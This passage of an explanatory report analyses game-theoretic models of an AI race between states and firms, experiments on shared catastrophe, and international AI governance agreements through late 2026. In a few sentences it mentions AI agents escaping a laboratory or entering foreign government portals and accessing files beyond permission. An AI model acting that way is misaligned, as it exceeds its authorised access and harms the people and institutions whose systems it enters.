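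Roussel and colleagues have shown that a pause can be in a state's interest, which many critics of a moratorium deny. But their model assumes a generous form of pause, in which a pausing state can still win the race and then builds superintelligence with no risk. A real pause would delay the benefits and might leave some of the danger in place, so the true thresholds would be higher. Their description of σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible is also doubtful, because in the equations one of the two states always builds it. Instead, σ measures how far luck decides who wins, and more luck favours restraint because speed then counts for less.

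The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to prohibit superintelligence. Neither fact affects the algebra, but both are reasons to look closely at the chosen values. If racing carried a 5% risk, evenly matched states with W = 1 and σ = 0.1 would race at any C up to about 2.9, almost twice the limit at a 15% risk.

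### When a larger catastrophe does not help

On this account, a state that fears catastrophe enough will stop racing. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion. Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, restates the model, which he attributes to Tan. Let V be the value of the technology, π the probability that it is safe, D the damage if it is not, I the cost of deploying it, and S the share of V that goes to the follower. The two positions are then worth

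Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected damage, (1 − π)D, appears in both lines because the disaster hits both states whoever causes it. It therefore cancels when a state compares leading with following. Leading is better than following when V is above I/((1 − 2S)π), whatever the value of D. But leading is worth more than nothing only when V is above (I + (1 − π)D)/((1 − S)π), a threshold that rises with D.

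The Suicide Region is the range between those two values, where each state races even though it expects a net loss from doing so. If S = 0.2, π = 0.85 and I = 1, states will race once V is above about 2. But leading has a positive expected value only when V is above 3.7 if D is 10, or above 23.5 if D is 100. Making the catastrophe ten times worse therefore widens the region without changing the point at which states start to race.

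In Roussel and colleagues' model, a pause lowers the probability of catastrophe because a cautious state might win the race. In Tan's model, someone will deploy the technology anyway and the risk is the same whoever does it, so holding back only affects who leads. Tan's model matches the case in the worked example where the second racer adds no risk.

Whether a leader gains by holding back probably depends on how independent its rivals are. If a follower would build the same system a few months later with the same care, Tan is close to right about the leader's choice. If followers advance largely by imitating or stealing the leader's models, a pause by the leader also slows everyone behind it and gives safety researchers more time. Even in the first, worse case, Tan's equations imply that sharing the gains can prevent a race when fear of disaster cannot, because the value of V at which states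 start to race rises without limit as the follower's share S approaches one half.

### What rivals know about each other

A race also depends on what each side knows about the other. Most later work builds on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which several teams race to build a transformative AI and each chooses its level of safety, s, once. According to *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), each team's score is its capability minus s, and the highest score wins. The winner's s, between 0 and 1, is the probability that no disaster follows. A disaster gives every team a payoff of 0, winning safely is worth 1, and a rival's safe win is worth 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

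Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities exactly and one is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the follower can overtake it by choosing a level just below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ to the follower, and letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s, where e is the enmity between the teams. The follower will overtake whenever es is greater than Δ, so the leader stays ahead only if its safety level is at most Δ/e. With complete enmity (e = 1) and a lead of 0.1, the leader must cut safety to 0.1 to win, close to the minimum of zero, which leaves a 10% chance of avoiding disaster.

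The teams are safer when they know less about their own and each other's capabilities. In one case, two teams have complete enmity and capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 2. If neither team knows its own capability or the other's, both choose full safety and the risk of disaster is zero, because cutting safety only slightly improves a team's chance of winning and makes any win more dangerous. The risk rises to about 33% if each team knows only its own capability, and to about 42% if each knows both.

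*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) finds that knowledge of rivals' capabilities can make a race either safer or more dangerous. Some states learn that they are far apart and compete less, while others learn that they are close and cut safety to win. Which effect is larger depends on how decisive the race is, meaning how much a small lead raises the chance of victory. Public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge except in very decisive races. The warning about information from Armstrong and colleagues therefore applies mainly to very decisive races, since the higher score always wins in their model.

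*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models the race over time, whereas the previous two models treat it as a single choice. Fudenberg and Koh wrote it after the heads of several American AI companies had endorsed slowing frontier development, and its players are two firms. At every moment, each firm picks a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (a race). A safety threshold, which represents safety research and institutional preparedness, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. No disaster can occur while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can strike at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits. Pacing means advancing along the threshold at speed g.

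A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at the smaller rate β with its rival's. If both advance together, their profits grow at rate α − β. Racing raises capability faster than pacing does, by 1 − g per unit of time. The effective hazard also matters. It is a single disaster rate that summarizes the danger of racing forever from the threshold.

When the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), the extra growth from racing outweighs the danger, and the firms cannot sustain pacing. Both earn more by racing together than by pacing together, so this is not a prisoner's dilemma. When the hazard is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria, and the firms face a stag hunt, as the states did in the worked example. Above (1 − g)α, a firm gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does, so permanent racing is no longer an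 equilibrium, though pacing still is. Faster safety progress and more patient firms both favour pacing.

In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, which puts the boundaries at 0.5 and 1. The effective hazard is 0.9, between the two. Both firms would prefer to pace together, but a firm with a small lead gets 0.3448 for each unit of its initial profit if it races at once, against 0.3396 if it slows down while its rival keeps racing, and that 1.5% difference is enough to keep the race going.

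Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each firm sees its rival's progress only after a delay, as happens when companies use new models internally before releasing them. A firm that cheats can race unseen during the delay and keep the lead it builds. Pacing fails at a low hazard and survives at a high one, whatever the length of the delay. At hazards in between, it lasts only if the delay is short enough for the threat of a renewed race to deter cheating.

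Firms may have to catch a cheat quickly. If the disaster rate is constant above the threshold and the example's other numbers stay the same, including the discount rate of 3, firms can tolerate a delay of about 0.6 units of time at a disaster rate of 0.9. One unit is the time a racing firm takes to gain one unit of capability. At a disaster rate of 0.6, they can tolerate a delay of only about 0.09 units, so firms that fear disaster less need to catch a cheat sooner. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the delay.

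The paper suggests that its results might also apply to the United States and China, though it models firms rather than states. In a disaster, the firms lose only future profits, whereas a state would also lose citizens and territory, which should make restraint easier. But restraint may also be harder for states because no government knows exactly where the safety threshold is, as the firms in the model do.

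Openness about capabilities makes teams more reckless in Armstrong and colleagues' model, but it helps firms slow down in Fudenberg and Koh's. The firms choose repeatedly, so they can use what they learn about what a rival does to reward restraint and respond to a breach, whereas a team that chooses only once and learns the race is close can only decide how much safety to give up.

Governments would gain most from information that shows whether a rival is keeping an agreement. Without an agreement, a leak showing that a rival is only weeks behind could lead both sides to cut corners on safety. Information about compliance is hard to separate in practice from information about strength, since an inspector who counts a rival's processors to check compliance also learns how strong the rival is.

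### Does racing defeat its own purpose?

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in "The Manhattan Trap" (2025) that the case for racing to build superintelligence undermines itself. People who want to race usually believe that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage. But if that is true, a rival has a reason to go to war before it loses, and haste makes it more likely that nobody controls the system. A government that did control it might no longer need the consent of its citizens, so a democracy that won the race could still lose the democratic government it was trying to protect. Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a stag hunt, in which each country does best to hold back if it expects the others to do the same.

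Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make a similar argument with payoff tables. They start with the game as advocates of racing see it, a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual restraint is worth 3 to each side, racing alone 4, holding back alone 0 and a mutual race 2. They then lower the value of a mutual race to 1 because it brings catastrophic risks, and the value of racing alone to 3 because the first state to build AGI may not be able to dominate the others. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

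The conclusion is fragile on those numbers. Against a rival that holds back, a state gets 3 whether it races or not, and against a rival that races, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is never worse and sometimes better, so any doubt that the rival will hold back favours racing. In a stag hunt, holding back must be strictly better than racing when the rival also holds back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum have a stronger case for this than their tables show, because they expect cooperation to bring further benefits, such as joint work on safety. They also say that the figures are only a rough ranking, and that the tables leave out the possibility that extinction might be far worse than domination by a rival.

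Another reason to hold back, drawn from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, is that racing weakens safety research. Carlsmith compares the level of AI that developers can handle safely with the level they have reached. Much safety research consists of tests that show when a system is about to pass the safe level. These tests are useful only if developers can stop when the results are bad, and developers in a race may feel unable to.

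Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that a state that races makes its rival more likely to race. In the worked example, when C = 6, a state should pause if it thinks its rival has a 50% chance of pausing. If a hostile speech or a crash programme lowers that estimate to 30%, the state should race, even though the technology has not changed.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum judged in 2025 that no race to AGI was yet under way. Governments had invested little in frontier systems, researchers still moved between leading laboratories and countries, and anyone could download many of the frontier models. President Trump has since talked of winning "super intelligence", which makes that judgment harder to maintain for the United States but does not establish that China would race whatever Washington did. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a state should do if it were certain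 that its rival would race regardless. In the worked example, such a state should race unless C is above 8.5. The argument that racing is self-defeating is therefore strong when a rival might respond to restraint, but much weaker when it would not.

### Experiments and simulation games

Economists can't run an AI race as an experiment, but they have tested how people behave when a group faces a shared catastrophe. In "Climate Negotiations Under Scientific Uncertainty" (2012), Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg put 400 German students into groups of ten. Each player had poker chips worth money and could keep them or contribute them to the group. Unless the group contributed at least 150 chips, a catastrophe cost every member €15. Players could announce non-binding proposals and pledges beforehand. In some versions the loss was uncertain, between €10 and €20, and in others the threshold was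 uncertain, between 100 and 200 chips.

Groups that knew the threshold usually averted the catastrophe, whether or not they knew how large the loss would be. When the threshold was uncertain, cooperation collapsed, and most groups did not contribute even 100 chips. Players have a stronger incentive to contribute when they know the threshold. If everyone knows that the group needs 150 chips and it is 15 short, one player's contribution can decide the outcome. If the threshold could be anywhere in a range of 100, an extra chip within that range reduces the probability of catastrophe by one percentage point. That saves the contributor 15 cents on average, less than the more valuable chips were worth. In a follow-up published in 2014, Barrett and Dannenberg narrowed the range and found that players often cooperated when the uncertainty was small but almost always failed when it was large.

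The students coped well with doubt about how bad a catastrophe would be, but badly with doubt about where the danger began. This is discouraging for AI, because researchers do not know how capable a system would have to be before people were likely to lose control of it. Roussel and colleagues put most weight on the severity of a catastrophe. If states behave as the students did, research that locates the dangerous level of capability may do more for cooperation than further warnings about severity.

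However, the experiments differ from an AI race in several ways. The students risked small sums and did not answer to voters or generals. A student who contributed less kept some money but gained no power over the others, so real states have a stronger reason to defect. Agreement should be easier in frontier AI, which has two main players rather than the ten in each group. The students' outcome depended on their total contributions, whereas one reckless developer might be enough to cause an AI catastrophe.

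Simulation games come closer to the subject but give weaker evidence. In Intelligence Rising, teams play governments and AI companies, choosing policies and research priorities over several rounds, and facilitators decide how uncertain actions turn out. "Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics" (Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 games run over four years. It reports that races were destabilising and that international cooperation was crucial to avoiding catastrophe. Players often reached international agreements, but these were not always robust. Cybersecurity was also very important, and unexpected crises could change the course of a game.

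These are the facilitators' own observations, and they ran no comparison in which the same players faced different rules. The designers also decided in advance how dangerous the technology was and how much safety work helped, so the games can show how people behave once they accept that racing is dangerous, but not whether it is dangerous in reality. Players who knew about the risk still struggled to make agreements last, which is informative, although officials with years to negotiate might do better or worse.

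### What the models leave out

Most of these models treat a state as one person with steady preferences. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that an American president belongs to a party that must win an election every four years. The benefits of a lead may arrive before the next election and the catastrophe long after it, so a leader may care less about C than the country does. Under Fudenberg and Koh's result on patience, players who discount the future more heavily are harder to keep to a slow pace. Voters could also push leaders toward restraint if they feared AI more than their leaders did.

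More players usually make restraint harder. In the example with capabilities between 0 and 2, two teams that know nothing choose full safety, but four such teams choose a safety level of only 0.5, which means an even chance of disaster. An agreement between the United States and China would leave out any third country that later became able to build frontier AI. A race also does not necessarily end when someone wins. Roussel and colleagues note that the loser might go on to build its own superintelligence, and the danger would then remain even if the winner had been careful.

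The owners of an AI company bear only part of the losses from a disaster, so the company may face a C of 3 where its country faces a C of 9. The company will then want to race when the country should pause. A government that decided to hold back would need the legal power to make its companies do the same, and enough information to know whether they had.

Leaders can also misjudge C, and one leader who underestimates it can be enough to cause a race that leaves both states worse off. Suppose one leader believes C is 3 and the other believes it is 6. The first will race whatever the other does. The second would have paused alongside a cautious rival but, knowing the first leader's view, will race too. If C is in fact 20, each state can expect −2.6 from the race, compared with 0.5 from a joint pause.

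## What have governments agreed so far?

Since 2023, governments have promised to discuss AI, share what they learn about its risks and, most recently, warn one another of serious incidents. None has accepted an externally verifiable limit on what AI it or its companies may build. The United States and China, whose restraint would matter most, agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for warnings but had not settled its details two months later.

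### Declarations, codes and a treaty

Many of the early agreements came out of a series of AI summits that began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023 and continued in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. The G7, a group of rich democracies, wrote a code of conduct for companies through its Hiroshima Process. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, drafted a treaty on AI.

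| Agreement | Who takes part | What they promise | How anyone checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima Process code, October 2023 | AI companies that choose to, at the G7's invitation | To test models for dangers and report on their limits | Companies answer a questionnaire, and the answers are public |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries, including the US and China, and the EU | To identify the risks of frontier AI together | No checks |
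| Seoul company commitments, May 2024 | 16 companies at first | To set risk thresholds, and not to develop or deploy a model that they cannot keep below them | Companies publish their own policies |
| Council of Europe convention, September 2024 | States that ratify it | To keep uses of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law | States report to a conference of the parties |
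| Paris statement, February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China but not the US or UK | To make AI open, inclusive and safe | No checks |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | More than 80 countries, including the US and China | To cooperate voluntarily on spreading AI's benefits and making it secure | No checks |

The Seoul commitments come closest to a limit on development, but companies made them, and each company chooses its own threshold and decides whether it has reached it. At the same summit, 27 countries and the European Union signed a statement agreeing to work towards shared thresholds in time for the next summit. China did not sign the statement, and the Paris summit nine months later produced no thresholds.

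The Council of Europe's convention has the most legal force, because it binds the states that ratify it. It mainly concerns the rights of people affected by AI, such as someone denied a public benefit by a biased program. It does not cover national defence or most research done before a system's release, and states need not apply it to their national security work. The United States signed the convention in 2024 under President Biden, but signing a treaty without ratifying it does not oblige a country to carry out its terms.

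Several governments have also founded institutes that test AI models. Nine countries and the European Union linked theirs in a network in November 2024, and the institutes have since run joint tests. China was not among the founders. The network gives governments a way to compare testing methods, which any later agreement would need, but the institutes cannot stop a company from training or releasing a model.

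### The United Nations and China's proposed organisation

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is one of two AI bodies that the UN General Assembly created in August 2025. Its 40 experts serve three-year terms in a personal capacity and review the evidence on AI's risks and benefits in an annual report. The report may inform policy but not prescribe it, and military uses are outside the panel's remit. The panel cannot demand data from a company or inspect a laboratory. Even so, the United States voted against appointing the members in February 2026, when the Assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2.

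The other body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, is an annual meeting open to every UN member, and to companies and researchers. It first met in Geneva in July 2026. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, said later that 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in a debate on AI before, according to Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“* (2026). Delegates discussed whether countries in the same region could share AI processors, but this is still only a proposal. The meeting's main achievement so far is its attendance, because its chairs summarise what delegates say and do not negotiate commitments.

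The panel held its second meeting in November alongside a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, as WAM's *Noura Al Kaabi participates in Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety* (2026) reports. One of its papers recommends testing models in local languages. Vukosi Marivate, a member of the panel, said that models perform considerably worse in African languages and Caribbean creoles. A safety test in English may therefore reveal little about how a model behaves in much of the world.

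Guterres and Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, ended the Bridgetown summit on 23 November by calling on states to start discussing a "multilateral AI Risk Management Framework", according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. Guterres wants it ready within a year. Independent examiners would test advanced models, and states would report serious incidents across borders. He is asking for compatible national rules, not a single set of world rules. The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said before the summit that the framework would be neither a treaty nor a regulation, according to Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*.

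The call is not binding. Berliner Zeitung found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing, and the hosts' declaration named no donors for a proposed fund of about $3 billion to help poorer countries build their AI capabilities. Figures that Gill quoted from the World Development Report show the need for such help. Rich countries have 500 teams that respond to computer security incidents, while low-income countries have six. A government without such a team might not notice an AI-assisted attack in time to report it.

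The Bridgetown agenda left out military uses. States have discussed autonomous weapons separately in Geneva for more than a decade, and shortly before the summit they extended those talks to 2028 without agreeing on a ban.

In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a different body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, with headquarters provisionally in Shanghai. Chinese officials said it would encourage joint innovation, help members get access to AI, narrow the gap between rich and poor countries, and coordinate rules and standards. They did not propose that it should inspect or restrict what China's own developers build. The organisation could still matter for safety if its standards became a condition of trade and China accepted them at home as well.

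### The United States and China

Biden and Xi agreed in San Francisco in November 2023 that their governments should hold talks on AI. Officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The foreign ministry led the Chinese side, and the National Security Council and State Department led the American side. Two years later they had not met again, according to World Journal's *落實元首共識 中國外交部：將與美展開AI議題政府對話* (2026). When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi also agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported.

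The two governments announced more in September, after Xi's three-day visit to Washington. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House fact sheet, and Mint's *US-China AI hotline* gives the Chinese foreign ministry's account. The table shows both accounts alongside what each side said about the leaders' next meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November.

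| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | A "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November | An AI dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next round in November |
| Incidents | A bilateral channel for "SI incidents" | A channel for AI-related incidents |
| Terminology | Both countries will say "super intelligence" | China "respects" the wording the US uses |
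| Shenzhen, military use | People must take part in military decisions made with AI | AI must always remain under human control |
| Shenzhen, further steps | The two leaders will set "joint guardrails" | The two countries should communicate and coordinate more to prevent security risks |

The two governments' September accounts of the dialogue and the channel match closely, which suggests that officials had negotiated the wording. Their accounts of the terminology differ. The White House reported an agreement, while a Chinese spokesperson, quoted in Global Times' *Chinese FM comments on US' use of 'superintelligence' instead of 'artificial intelligence'*, said only that China attached importance to the American position. The name itself matters little, but such different descriptions of a conversation about one word are a reason for some caution about the governments' separate accounts of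 unwritten promises about weapons.

The incident channel is the most practical result of the talks. A government may race because it wrongly expects its rival to, so a quick way to correct mistakes is useful even without any limit on development. If an AI agent escaped from an American laboratory and attacked a Chinese power company, a call could persuade Beijing that it was an accident. However, Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would tell the other. The details were still to come in Shenzhen, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* (2026).

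Some people have compared the channel to the Cold War hotline, which Washington and Moscow set up in 1963. In 1971 the two governments also agreed on a list of events that each must report to the other immediately, including any unexplained incident that might lead to the detonation of a nuclear weapon, and unidentified objects detected by missile warning systems. The United States and China have published no such list for AI. The channel also works only if both governments are willing to talk. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon said that China's defence minister had declined to speak to his American counterpart. And because the channel is bilateral, it doesn't help countries like Australia, where an American company's agent entered the health insurance portal in June.

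Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who led the American preparations, described larger ambitions in a speech on 10 November. He said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in command of them, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026). This could help both countries with little disadvantage to either, since sharing a good test for dangerous behaviour doesn't make a rival's models any stronger. But comparing methods is a much smaller step than sharing results, and letting the other side run the tests would be a larger step still. Bessent also said that the two countries should "harbor no illusions" about their differences.

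After Shenzhen, Bessent described the agreement on military decisions to CNBC. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) gives two versions of it from that interview. In one, people should take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the other, "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", which would allow a drone to choose its own targets once an operation had begun. Neither version specifies what the person has to do, and an officer with ten seconds to approve a machine's recommendation is involved only formally. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, made a similar point in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). He said that without clear limits on which decisions belong to people, commanders under pressure could come to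 rely on the machine's recommendations.

According to VOA, no written statement released after the talks included this understanding. In that respect it is weaker than the agreement Biden and Xi reached in Lima in November 2024, when both governments published the view that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither provided for inspections, but the Lima agreement gave each government a written text to hold the other to.

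The "joint guardrails" that Trump announced on 20 November are even vaguer. No one has explained what they would contain, when officials would negotiate them or how they would apply in the two countries. WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026) calls them a new move for a president who had insisted that regulation would help China. The guardrails fit his preference for bilateral deals over "globalist regulation", which he had rejected again in Shenzhen the day before, but they may come to nothing.

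Access to technology is a further obstacle. In Washington, Xi urged the two countries to use their respective strengths instead of guarding against each other, according to The Korea Times' *Xi says US, China reach new trade arrangement during summit with Trump* (2026). Li Yan, who heads an institute at a Beijing think tank close to the Chinese state, is more direct. In *華盛頓會晤勾勒中美人工智能共處新輪廓* (2026), an article on the September summit, Li writes that a responsible country must not use core technology as leverage or stretch the idea of national security to block supply chains. The American government treats safety and access as separate issues. Its November chip restrictions also cover processors in foreign data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. If China demands easier access to chips in return for restraint, it will be asking for what the United States is least willing to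 give.

### Agreements among the willing

Other governments have begun to act without waiting for the two leading powers. By November, 32 states and the European Commission had signed a call by Norway and Finland for control of frontier models, according to Gill. French President Emmanuel Macron told the Bridgetown summit by video that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the Paris Call for AI Security. Both calls are political appeals, and their signatories have not agreed to be inspected.

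Macron also suggested denying market access to companies that did not accept such principles, which could give the principles some force. Mottley similarly wants each government to make it a condition of purchase that it can switch off the AI systems it buys, and she thinks a laboratory should pay if its agent hacks a bank in Barbados. Countries that cannot build frontier AI still buy it, so a large enough group of them could impose conditions that developers would find expensive to refuse, though Barbados could not do so alone. Buyers also have no influence over systems that a company or an army uses only internally.

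The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants Britain to act as an honest broker for a global agreement on AI when it takes over the presidency of the G20, a forum of major economies, from the United States in December 2026, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*. He is aiming for a "pact" on common standards at the leaders' summit in Manchester in November 2027. Few people know what form it would take, according to a report from the news site Politico relayed in enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), and Burnham would need the agreement of the United States and China.

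Burnham is unlikely to get much from the G20 summit in Miami in December 2026. The American hosts have cut the forum's 16 working groups to four tracks and made AI innovation one of three main themes (NDTV Profit, *Navigating A Narrowed Agenda*, 2026). A White House official said that Washington would press the other members not to create new bodies to oversee AI (Stan, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*, 2026). Burnham's government is expected to avoid any substantial step in Miami and start private talks instead. Trump and Xi were also due to meet there, which would give them another chance to explain their guardrails.

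### Pressure for restraint

Neither leading power has offered to slow down. After the September summit, Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, has said that one should fit the brakes before taking to the road, but he was defending a policy of giving development and safety equal weight, not agreeing to go slower. Li calls the situation a prisoner's dilemma in which the calls to brake grow louder while everyone speeds up, because nobody will pause alone. Li also asks whether the two countries could jointly control the pace of development. This is a scholar's question, not a Chinese offer, but the Chinese government listens to Li's institution.

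Some of the pressure to slow down comes from the AI industry. In an essay published on 12 September 2026, "We Must Pace the Frontier", Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate the speed of their progress, and that countries cooperate on it globally. He proposed this even though he wants the United States to stay ahead of China. Anthropic committed on its own to admitting evaluators, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same, the news agency ANI reported. Companies can do this without anyone's permission, but only governments can extend the arrangement to foreign rivals.

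The industry is divided, though. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) contrasts the executives who want to slow down with the heads of Nvidia and Meta, who want to press on. Opinions also differ within Meta, whose chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote on 22 November that it was hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are. The Trump administration has so far responded with self-regulation. In late September the president and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord, unenforceable in court, on internal controls and outside auditors.

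Voters seem to be more cautious than their governments. In a spring 2025 poll of 3,128 American adults by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, 80% chose keeping rules for AI safety and data security even if development slowed, while 9% chose developing AI as fast as possible even with fewer rules. In a Future of Life Institute survey of 2,000 American adults that autumn, 64% said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. In a January 2025 YouGov poll of more than 2,000 British adults, 60% favoured a ban on developing AI smarter than humans.

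The last two results should be discounted somewhat, because the Future of Life Institute and ControlAI, which commissioned the British poll, both campaign for restrictions. More importantly, none of the poll questions mentioned that a rival might continue development. People who want slower development at home may change their minds if told that China will not slow down, which is the situation governments believe they face. The polls suggest that the public would support an American president who negotiated mutual restraint, but they are weaker evidence that voters would back a pause by the United States alone.

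### Rules that governments impose at home

The European Union's AI Act, which applies in all 27 member states, is the closest thing to an international rule with compliance checks. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can demand information, evaluate a model itself, fine the company and restrict the model's sale. American and Chinese companies must comply to offer such models in the EU. But the Act does not limit how capable a model may be, and it gives the EU little power over models that developers keep out of the European market.

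China requires companies to register generative AI services with its internet regulator before offering them to the public. The United States can act more abruptly, as its June order to Anthropic showed. Both governments therefore already have some power to delay or withdraw a model, but neither has promised the other to use that power or agreed to let the other check whether it does.

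## Why might nations need shared institutions?

The case for global governance of AI rests on four premises: AI could cause harms that cross borders, no state can prevent these harms alone, voluntary restraint is unstable, and institutions can make restraint serve each state's interests. Anyone who accepts all four has a reason to want common rules, but not yet to prefer a particular body to make them.

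### Testing the premises

Some AI harms cross borders, as when an American company's agent opened files on an Australian government portal, but many stay within one country. If a city uses a biased program to decide who gets housing benefit, the victims live there and can take the matter to their own courts and councillors. The same is true of much of what AI may do to jobs and schools. The case for global rules rests on the risks of escaped systems, engineered pathogens, attacks on common software and accidental war.

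The more of the danger that starts abroad, the less a state can do alone to prevent these harms. Ozone depletion is a comparable case. A chapter by the economist Scott Barrett in the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006) cites American government estimates from 1988, the year after states negotiated the Montreal Protocol. If the United States had made the required cuts alone, the benefits to Americans would have been 65 times the cost, but the cuts would have done little to protect the ozone layer in the long run. Depletion would still have reached 49% by 2100, compared with 50% if nobody had made any cuts and 1.2% under the protocol.

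Frontier AI development is concentrated in the United States and China. Either country could remove a large part of today's danger by restraining its own companies, but it could not remove the danger from the other's companies. Other countries will also be able to build dangerous systems if the cost of matching a given model keeps falling.

Voluntary restraint is sometimes stable. In the worked example of two states that each race or pause, a state that feared catastrophe enough would pause without a treaty, even if its rival raced. Five countries, including the United States, banned ozone-destroying chemicals in aerosols in the late 1970s, before any treaty obliged them to. But governments acting alone tend to stop where the burden of further restraint would exceed the benefit to their own citizens. Barrett (1999) calls decentralised choice "fatal to the collective good" in a prisoner's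 dilemma played once. In a stag hunt, restraint can last only while each side expects the other to keep it up. Whether voluntary restraint is stable therefore depends on the kind of race, and a government that does not know which kind it is in has reason to want an arrangement that would work in the harder case.

### What institutions do for self-interested states

If both sides would gain from restraint, they might strike a bargain without any institution. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that bargaining can solve such problems under certain conditions. The political scientist Robert Keohane, in *After Hegemony* (1984), illustrates the idea with a paint factory whose soot dirties the washing at a nearby laundry. The factory could stop the soot for $10,000, while the laundry would have to spend $20,000 to dry its washing indoors. Even if the law allows the soot, the laundry can pay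 the factory $15,000 to stop it, which leaves each of them $5,000 better off.

Keohane replies that Coase's result requires clear legal liability, perfect information and costless bargaining, and that world politics has none of these. States can partly compensate by creating what he calls international regimes, which are shared principles, rules and procedures in a particular area. A regime need not have authority over its members, who impose any penalties themselves. Keohane compares regimes to the unenforceable understandings that a few large firms in an industry may reach.

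Keohane considers information the most important thing a regime provides. He borrows an example from the used-car market. Buyers cannot tell a good car from a bad one, so they offer less for all of them, and owners of good cars may then refuse to sell. A government that sincerely promises to pause AI development has a similar problem, because a government that planned to cheat would make the same promise.

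Reliable reports that a rival is pausing may be enough to persuade a state to pause too in a stag hunt, but they would make no difference in a prisoner's dilemma played once, where a state does better by racing whatever its rival does.

Open governments have an advantage in making agreements because outsiders can more easily judge the intentions of a government whose decisions they can follow. The leaks that American officials often complain about can therefore help the United States make agreements. By the same reasoning, Beijing's secrecy makes even a sincere Chinese promise less valuable to Washington. But openness can also weaken trust, since foreigners who watch an administration contradict itself may doubt that its leaders can carry out what they sign.

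A regime also makes dealings repeat. Keohane notes that under the post-war trade rules, an unfair tariff was no longer a single quarrel. It became a violation that could affect a country's dealings on many other matters. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's version of the race as its advocates see it, a prisoner's dilemma, can show what repetition adds. Joint restraint is worth 3 to each state, racing alone 4 and a joint race 2. Suppose the states choose again every year, a breach leads to a joint race for ever, and each state values next year's payoff at a fraction d of this year's. A cheat gains 1 now and loses 1 in every later year. Restraint therefore pays when

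d/(1 − d) ≥ 1

which is true when d is at least one half.

AI may upset this calculation, because nobody may be able to punish a cheat that gets far enough ahead. Let p be the probability that a year of racing alone produces a permanent lead, worth 4 in every later year. Restraint then pays only when

d(1 − p) ≥ 1/2

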